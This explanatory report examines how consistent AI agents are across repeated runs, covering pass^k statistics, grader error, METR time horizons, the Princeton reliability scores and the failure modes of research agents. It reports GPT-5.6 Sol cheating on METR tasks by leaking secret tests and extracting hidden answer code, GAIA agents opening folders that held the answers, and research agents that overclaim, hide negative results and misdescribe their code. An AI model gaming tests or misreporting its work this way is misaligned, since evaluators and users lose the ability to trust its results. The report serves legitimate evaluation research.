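In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same repair at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One run then mentioned searching for a piece of code, while the other mentioned checking the source code. The first run looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Bjarnason's group expects longer tasks to amplify such differences, but did not test this.

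Setting the temperature to zero can also make the agent worse. With one scaffold, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chose this setting to reduce noise would be measuring a weaker agent than the one people would use.

#### Separating the causes

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate the causes of unreliability by changing them one at a time. They used OSWorld, a test in which agents use ordinary desktop programs and a script checks the outcome. Research agents also face changing screens, vague instructions and a choice of plans, though OSWorld's tasks aren't research tasks. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

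To remove the models' own randomness, researchers ran three small open models at temperature zero, using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on other requests. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. None of the three became fully consistent. UI-TARS, for example, succeeded in 29.0% of single runs, above its pass^3 of 20.5%. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer the agent was operating, where a window might take slightly longer to load, for example. Giving the agent the same written plan for every run didn't reliably help either.

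The group tested other causes on three stronger models. The table gives each model's success rate on a single run, followed by its pass^3.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
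| Clearer instructions and a plan refined from earlier runs | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes did not affect how to do the task, yet Claude solved significantly fewer tasks every time. The smaller differences for GPT-5 and Kimi could be due to chance. Websites and software tools change in more serious ways between runs, so a research agent that depends on them may vary more.

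Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect. The original instructions often allowed several reasonable readings, but the script accepted only some of them. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the script counted as success. GPT-5's pass^3 rose by 12 points, but its single-run success rate also rose by more than 10 points, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. For Kimi, the gap grew. Clearer instructions mainly helped these two models succeed more often and did less to make their results repeatable.

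To study differences in planning, the group let each model try a task several times, labelled the attempts right or wrong, and wrote a plan based on what had worked. After two rounds, the gap between single-run success and pass^3 narrowed by about three points for GPT-5 and Kimi but widened slightly for Claude. This suggests that some unreliability comes from choosing a different plan each time. However, the measurement is imperfect because the plan also gives the agent information it may not have had.

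Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared two ways of giving an agent up to five retries. In one, the agent was told only that it had failed, and in the other, a simulated user explained how its work differed from what was wanted. Kimi's pass^3 was 49.6% without explanations and 63.4% with them. Both kinds of retry require a known correct outcome, which an open research question doesn't have.

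Clarifying the instructions is less useful for testing research agents. A researcher who asks whether a training method improves a model leaves open which data to use, what to compare the method with and how large an improvement matters. A tester who settles these choices in advance gets more consistent results but no longer measures whether the agent can make them well.

Some causes of varying results act too slowly to show up in a single batch of runs. For example, a provider may update its model, or someone may publish the answer. An agent with web access that failed on one of the Erdős conjectures in September might succeed in November by finding someone else's proof online.

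### When the score is unreliable

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of good results, a perfect agent would pass the 59-run test only about 5% of the time. Even if the grader wrongly rejected 2% of good results, the perfect agent would pass only about 30% of the time.

Errors in grading can also look like inconsistency in the agent. If a grader rejects one good result in ten at random, two identical, correct reports will get different verdicts 18% of the time. The tester can detect these random errors by having the same report graded twice without telling the grader, but this won't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

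If the tester knows how often the grader errs, she can correct the average. With *t* as the share of right results that the grader accepts and *f* as the share of wrong ones, the agent's true success rate is

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For example, if the observed rate is 80%, *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.1, the true rate is about 82%. But she can measure *t* and *f* only on results that she already knows to be right or wrong, and open-ended research provides few of those. She also can't tell from the correction which verdicts were mistaken.

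Lee points out that people may not agree on whether a long piece of work was done well, and that employers already struggle to judge such work by humans. METR found that models designed no useful evaluations, which is clear evidence about their capability but not their consistency, because they had no successes to repeat. The finding also rests on METR's judgment alone. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the four-part scheme, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, according to Newsroom America, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

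#### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Automatic scoring avoids disagreements between graders, but an agent may find a way to exploit it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

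The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for writing the program. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

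The standard method is the best of the three for judging reliability, because a user who asks for a faster program and gets one that only passes the tests by cheating can't use it, regardless of what the model might have done honestly. But the method still counts cheating as a success when METR doesn't detect it. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got a different number from the same model.

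More runs would have narrowed the interval around each estimate, but the tester would still have had to decide which estimate to believe. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

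### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite take people 16 hours or more. If an agent solves three of those five, its true success rate on tasks like them could be from about 15% to 95%. Even if it solves all five, the rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Running the same five tasks more often would barely reduce this uncertainty.

A few tasks can therefore greatly change the estimates for the best models. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The choice of statistical method has also begun to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

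METR had already enlarged the suite in January, when it also reported changing or removing tasks with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or weaknesses that made cheating easy. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved too many of its tasks.

Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them too. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept such work, since they might have to leave their jobs for it.

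The length of a task is uncertain when only a few people have attempted it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using code written mostly by AI. METR bases a task's length on the times of the people who completed it, or on an estimate if nobody did. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than any model's actual horizon.

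Working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

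### Cheaper designs and what they give up

A tester limited to 60 runs has to decide how to divide them. The next table uses the variation that Sediqin and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long professional tasks.

| Design | Standard error of the average score | What it shows about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 5.5 points | Nothing |
| 20 tasks, 3 runs each | 8.8 points | Which tasks give mixed results, roughly |
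| 6 tasks, 10 runs each | 15.7 points | A rough success rate for each task |

Testing an agent on fewer tasks, with more runs of each, makes sense when a laboratory plans to give it the same few jobs repeatedly, such as checking a training run every morning. The result applies only to those jobs. Someone who wants to know how the agent will do on new research questions learns more from a larger number of tasks.

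A paired comparison runs two agents on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where their results differ. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used one such method, McNemar's test, in their own experiments. If *b* tasks go from unreliable to reliable and *c* tasks go the other way, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above about 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 improvements and 10 setbacks, the value is 10. Pairing cancels out differences in task difficulty, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. If a new agent does better on six of 20 tasks, worse on one and the same on the rest, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance one time in eight. The comparison also shows only which agent is better, so both may still be too unreliable to use.

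Testing a long project in parts doesn't reduce the computing needed to support a claim of 95% reliability. A tester could split a replication into five parts, such as preparing the data and training the model, and start the agent on each part with correct files from the previous one. But if the parts succeed independently, the probability that all five pass *n* times is the same as the probability that the whole project passes *n* times. The tester still needs 59 runs of every part, which take as much computing as 59 complete projects.

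Segments do have other advantages. The tester can run them in parallel, and short results are easier to grade. She also gets more information about the later parts, because if each part succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of complete runs reach the fifth part without an earlier error. But every segment starts from correct files, so the test misses errors that an agent makes only after its own earlier mistakes. The tester has also done the planning for the agent by deciding where to divide the task.

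Records of real work cost almost nothing extra to collect, because the laboratory is already paying for the runs. They also include the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. Naam argues that tests with automatic scoring favour clear-cut work. But staff rarely give an agent the same task twice, so the records can't be used to measure how consistent it is on any one task. They also cover only the tasks people choose to delegate.

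An agent's success rate on real work depends partly on which tasks its users give it. If an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and four-fifths of its tasks are easy, its success rate is 68%. If a new version succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but users trust it enough to make half of its tasks hard, its success rate falls to 65%, although it is better at both kinds. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent if users learn which tasks to keep for themselves. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. A laboratory could correct for this by picking some of its delegated tasks at random and running both the old and the new agent on them several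 times, but it would have to pay for the extra runs and for someone to grade them.

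## How consistent are current agents when a task is repeated?

The broadest comparison of repeated runs comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who devised the division of reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In the final version of their paper, they tested agents built on 15 models and found that over two years of releases, agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. How far that finding holds depends on how they scored reliability.

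### Two tests and three disturbances

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). One test was GAIA, whose 165 questions have short, fixed answers that an agent finds by browsing the web, running code or reading files. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers.

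According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then disturbed the conditions in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but without changing the meaning.
- They made the agent's tools fail at random, for example with a timeout or a server error.
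- They changed the format of the tools' data, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the logs for rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

### Twelve scores

Rabanser and colleagues calculate twelve scores from these runs. Each goes from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

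| Part | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and the like vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with failing tools, divided by the normal rate |
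| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with reformatted data, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with rewritten instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches actual success rates |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure (0.5 for guessing) |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
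| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they happened |

To calculate outcome consistency, they take the agent's success rate *p̂* on each task and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2*p̂* − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Agent A from the first section, which always solves the same six tasks out of ten, would score 1. Agent B, which has a 60% chance on every task, would average about 0.23 with five runs per task. It would score 0.04 with unlimited runs, and its five-run score is higher because five runs sometimes agree by luck.

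The overall score is a simple average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

The consistency score is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, after the two action scores are averaged into one. The robustness score is the average of its three scores. The predictability score is the Brier score alone, which already reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overall average does not include safety.

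The Princeton group publishes the results on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For example, the leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean) at 0.839 for consistency, 0.844 for predictability and 0.973 for robustness, which average to 0.89.

### How much reliability has risen

In late November 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* listed all 15 agents with their scores averaged over the two tests. Success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

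These ranges aren't directly comparable because even the lowest-ranked agent scored 0.69 for reliability, so that score has less room to rise. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that each newer model closed. The next table shows this share for three pairs of models, using Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for Gemini, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page on Google.

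| Models and test | Success rate | Reliability | Distance closed: success | Distance closed: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | about 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | about 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | about 20% |

Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy in all three cases. The difference is modest on τ-bench and large on GAIA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as often as its predecessor but was only slightly more reliable. In the tracker's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

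GPT-5.5 had a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its outcome score on GAIA works out to about 0.59, so two runs of the same question disagreed roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents are less consistent on GAIA because its tasks are more open-ended. τ-bench allows only a few valid ways to change a booking, so a slight misreading of the request does limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading may lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on what it finds. Research is even more open-ended, so the GAIA results are probably the better guide to how consistently agents do research.

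The researchers don't expect the trend to continue in a straight line to perfect reliability, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, as they noted in their blog post on the first version of the study.

### An agent that always fails is consistent

The lowest-ranked agent in the tracker succeeded on 16.7% of runs and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. The top-ranked agent succeeded on 74.6% and scored 0.83. The consistency scores are close because a task on which every run fails counts as fully consistent.

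The τ-bench scores are precise enough to work out how many tasks each model solved consistently. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which suggests three runs on each of 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, or 130 in total, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 0.11, so GPT-5.5's outcome score of 0.829 means it had five such tasks. The table adds Claude 3 Haiku, from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

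| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved every time | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

GPT-5.5 was more dependable for users than GPT-5.2. It solved about 70% of the tasks on all three runs, compared with about half for GPT-5.2. Outcome consistency barely improved, because it reflects only the number of tasks with mixed results, which fell from six to five. A difference of one task could easily be chance.

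Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores this way so that progress on accuracy or reliability doesn't automatically count as progress on the other. Accuracy is meant to measure how often an agent fails, and reliability what its failures are like. This makes sense for comparing two agents with similar success rates, but a user who wants to know how many tasks an agent will get right every time needs pass^k.

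Outcome consistency is also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't score below 0.96 for outcome consistency, even if its failures are spread evenly over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. A very accurate agent therefore gets a high score whether or not its few failures are predictable.

An error in the first version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they were. The formula divided an estimate of the variance over unlimited runs by the variance in the observed runs. With five runs, that ratio is always 1.25 for a task with mixed results, so the score was negative and the software set it to zero. A task with four successes and one failure therefore got the same score as one that split three to two. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the Princeton group corrected it.

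The old scores are still useful because each one is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In March 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench listed 13 agents with scores from 0.31 (8 of 26 tasks) to 0.77 (20 of 26).

### Higher accuracy also raises predictability

Predictability has the opposite problem, because an agent's score can improve even when its confidence is no better at identifying its mistakes. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, raising its success rate from 30% to 80% improves its Brier score from 0.43 to 0.83 and its calibration score from 0.4 to 0.9. Its confidence is still the same for every task, so it can't be used to tell which results are wrong.

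If the 15 agents in the tracker are split into three groups of five by success rate, each group's averages can be compared with that imaginary agent's.

| Group | Average success rate | Average Brier score | Brier score if confidence were always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate five | 33% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Most accurate five | 77% | 0.81 | 0.80 |

On average, the most accurate agents scored barely better than they would have by reporting 90% confidence every time. Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom groups. Much of the apparent gain in reliability could therefore come from agents being right more often while remaining overconfident.

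Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong, because reporting the same confidence every time scores only 0.5. The average was 0.60 for the least accurate group and 0.67 for the most accurate. With one success and one failure from the most accurate group, confidence would therefore be higher on the success about two times in three. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

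### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Some failures in the original tests were caused by errors in the tests. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. Other tasks required changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

Errors in the answer key distort measures of reliability in two ways. An agent that handles the request correctly on every run is marked as failing every time, which counts as perfect consistency. If the agent is also confident in its answers, it is scored as overconfident.

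Rabanser and colleagues responded by using only the 26 sound tasks for their main results and comparing these with results from the full set. Success rates rose for every agent, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. One clear example is GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which they tested in March but left out of the final 15. Its success rate was 51.6% in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81, but its consistency rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. Wrong answer keys had made agents look more overconfident than they were, but they don't explain the lack of consistency.

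On GAIA, the agent could open a folder that contained the correct answers, some file paths revealed which test it was taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The Princeton group fixed all three problems before producing its final results and still found the same overall trend, with large gains in accuracy and much smaller gains in reliability.

### Other weaknesses of the study

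A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, supported the study's main argument but questioned several of its choices. Weighting the twelve scores equally may not suit a bank, where a broken rule does far more harm than a slow run. Some of the scores may also overlap, so the average could count the same strength twice. The reviewer also doubted whether a model's stated confidence means much, and whether one AI system can reliably judge how much harm another has done.

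The Princeton group asks agents how sure they are because most users of commercial models have no other way to measure confidence. Better methods need access to a model's internal probabilities, extra training data or a second model. The researchers acknowledge that using an AI judge is a limitation and plan to check its judgments against human ones. They also used only one scaffold for each test, and intend to try widely used ones such as Claude Code and Codex.

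The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The researchers' published program retries each failed tool call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would therefore see a lasting fault in only about 2% of calls, and an agent that makes ten calls would meet one in about a fifth of its runs. Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults, but this is little evidence of how they would cope with a database that is down for hours.

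The comparison between old and new models is also slightly uneven. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. Most of the oldest models therefore ran without random sampling, while several of the newest ran with it. This may make the newer models look less consistent than they would if all the models had run without it.

### From customer service to research

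Unlike GAIA and τ-bench, *ResearchGym* (February 2026) tests agents on research, by giving an agent a baseline to beat through its own end-to-end work. The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

The agent's one success shows that it can beat a baseline, but it never did so twice on any task. With only 15 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Completing a quarter of the sub-tasks is a much better result than one win in 15, but a user who needs a method that beats the baseline gains little from a partly finished project.

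### Repeatable errors and random errors

Tasks that an agent never solves need different fixes from tasks it solves only sometimes, and the balance between the two can change from one model to another. In the reconstructed τ-bench results, GPT-5.2 failed 31 runs, 21 to 24 of them on tasks it never solved and the other 7 to 10 on tasks it sometimes solved. GPT-5.5 failed only 16 runs, 6 to 9 of them on tasks it never solved and, again, 7 to 10 on tasks it sometimes solved.

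So nearly all of the improvement came from fewer repeatable failures, while random failures stayed about as common. The sample is small, and three failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. An agent with a 20% chance of success would fail three times in a row about half the time. If the pattern holds, though, it would explain how an agent can become much more useful without becoming noticeably more consistent.

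Running an agent again helps with random errors. If it has a two-thirds chance of getting a GAIA question right, at least one of three runs will be right 96% of the time, and at least two will be right 74% of the time. A user who can reliably check the answers will therefore nearly always get a right one, while one who takes a majority vote gains much less. If the agent's chance is only one third, a majority of the three runs will be right just 26% of the time, so voting gives a worse result than a single run.

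Developers can also try to reduce the variation. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order of those actions. They tentatively suggest that an agent could try different strategies during development and then follow one fixed plan in use. This would make the results more repeatable, but if the plan is wrong, an error that used to occur occasionally would occur on every run.

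When an agent makes the same error on every run, fixing it requires a change to the agent, its tools or its instructions. While checking their GAIA scaffold, the Princeton group found that the agent failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. Rerunning the agent would never have solved those tasks, but one repair removed the problem from all of them. If nobody can find the cause of an error, the user can give the task to a different model or a person.

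Errors that occur on every run are easier to find in testing than intermittent ones, if someone can recognise a wrong result. They appear in the first trial, whereas an error that ruins a third of runs has a 67% chance of not appearing in a single trial and a 30% chance of not appearing in any of three.

### Does greater capability bring reliability?

Results for the 15 agents in the tracker are mixed. The next table again splits them into groups of five by success rate and shows each group's average for each score.

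| Score | Least accurate five | Middle five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Choice of actions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Resources | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Faults | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Environment | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Wording | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
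| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Harm severity | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

More accurate agents broke fewer rules and handled reformatted data better. They were also much better calibrated, though higher accuracy alone would have produced part of that gain. Outcome consistency was lowest in the group with middling accuracy, which is expected because agents get the top consistency score on a task if they either always solve it or never solve it.

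More accurate agents were no more likely to take the same steps on each run, and only slightly better at signalling which results were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones in the same family. They think larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in accuracy was larger.

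More capable agents do solve more tasks on every attempt, which is the measure that matters most to someone who wants to delegate work. Out of 26 airline tasks, the number solved on every attempt was about six higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.2. METR's time horizons are consistent with this, since the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one. But an agent that solves more tasks every time may still give its user little warning that it could fail the others.

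All of this evidence comes from models released by May 2026. The tracker had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and it does not include GPT-6 Astra. The number of tasks an agent solves every time can change quickly, as GPT-5.5 came out little more than four months after GPT-5.2. There is less reason to assume that newer models are better at recognising their own mistakes, because this ability did not clearly improve over two years of releases on GAIA, the more open-ended test.

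## How do research agents fail, and do the failures show?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran shadow evaluations on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and graded the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

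One question was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a table-prediction model have changed in character. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, GPU credits and web access. It could send drafts to a separate reviewing model and to three outside AI review services.

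The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. People stepped in only to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

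The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the table paper got a 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses seemed reasonable to the reviewers and were close to the reviewers' own early ideas. But the reviewers thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

### Five causes of failure

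The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. It identified five causes:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. When a review attacked the design of an experiment, they narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
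- They didn't abandon failing projects. The table agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, and then never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained before the original deadline.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
- They lost track of their instructions. The persona agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

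The agents started with their most ambitious idea, so each time they hastily rejected one, they were left with a weaker one. The table agent eventually argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

### How much can two rejections show?

An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still have a 25% chance of failing twice in a row, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The low scores and the logs are stronger evidence, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both went wrong in similar ways.

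The graders knew an AI system had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves, which may have made them harsher on a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews but withheld one agent's paper and detailed logs because the corresponding human paper was still unpublished. They also acknowledge that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to the point of runaway superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan want future core teams to include researchers who disagree with them.

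The set-up may have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which may have encouraged the table agent to present its failed attempts as a finding. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 restarts in the table run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its context each time.

To find out whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. It found a real-world dataset, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificially altered data. But like the Claude agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

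One model used less than its budget and the other exceeded it, so the size of the budget probably wasn't the main problem. The failures were also similar in all five of the team's runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning, so running the agent again would probably not have produced a good paper.

### What goes wrong in 800 runs

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on a much larger scale. Their AutoResearchEval has 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what still puzzled them, but not how the paper resolved the puzzle. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a measurable target. Eight agents, each pairing a model with a scaffold, attempted every task once, producing 800 runs.

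Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data, and wrote down what had gone wrong. They grouped their notes into 45 failure patterns. Three experts then labelled 50 runs independently and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. An AI judge with access to all the files labelled the full set of runs.

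The judge's agreement with the experts on those 50 runs was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single pass. The experts confirmed about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and it found about 81% of the failures they had marked. False reports raise the total count and missed failures lower it, so the total should be roughly right. Agreement may be lower on new runs, because the experts had refined the definitions using the same 50 runs.

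The judge found about 16 failure patterns per run on average. These were among the most common:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent's own review finds a serious flaw, but the conclusion stays | 82.5% |
| The report overclaims and hides negative results | 78.1% |
| The method doesn't support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code doesn't do what the report describes | 72.1% |
| The agent validates its result with a test that couldn't fail | 69.0% |
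| The agent measures something other than what the task requires | 68.1% |

Crashes, numerical errors and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. This group includes seven of the 45 patterns, so it would account for about 16% of failures if all patterns were equally common. The count gives a mild overstatement the same weight as a fatal flaw. Human papers also overclaim, and only auditing them with the same method could show how much worse the agents are.

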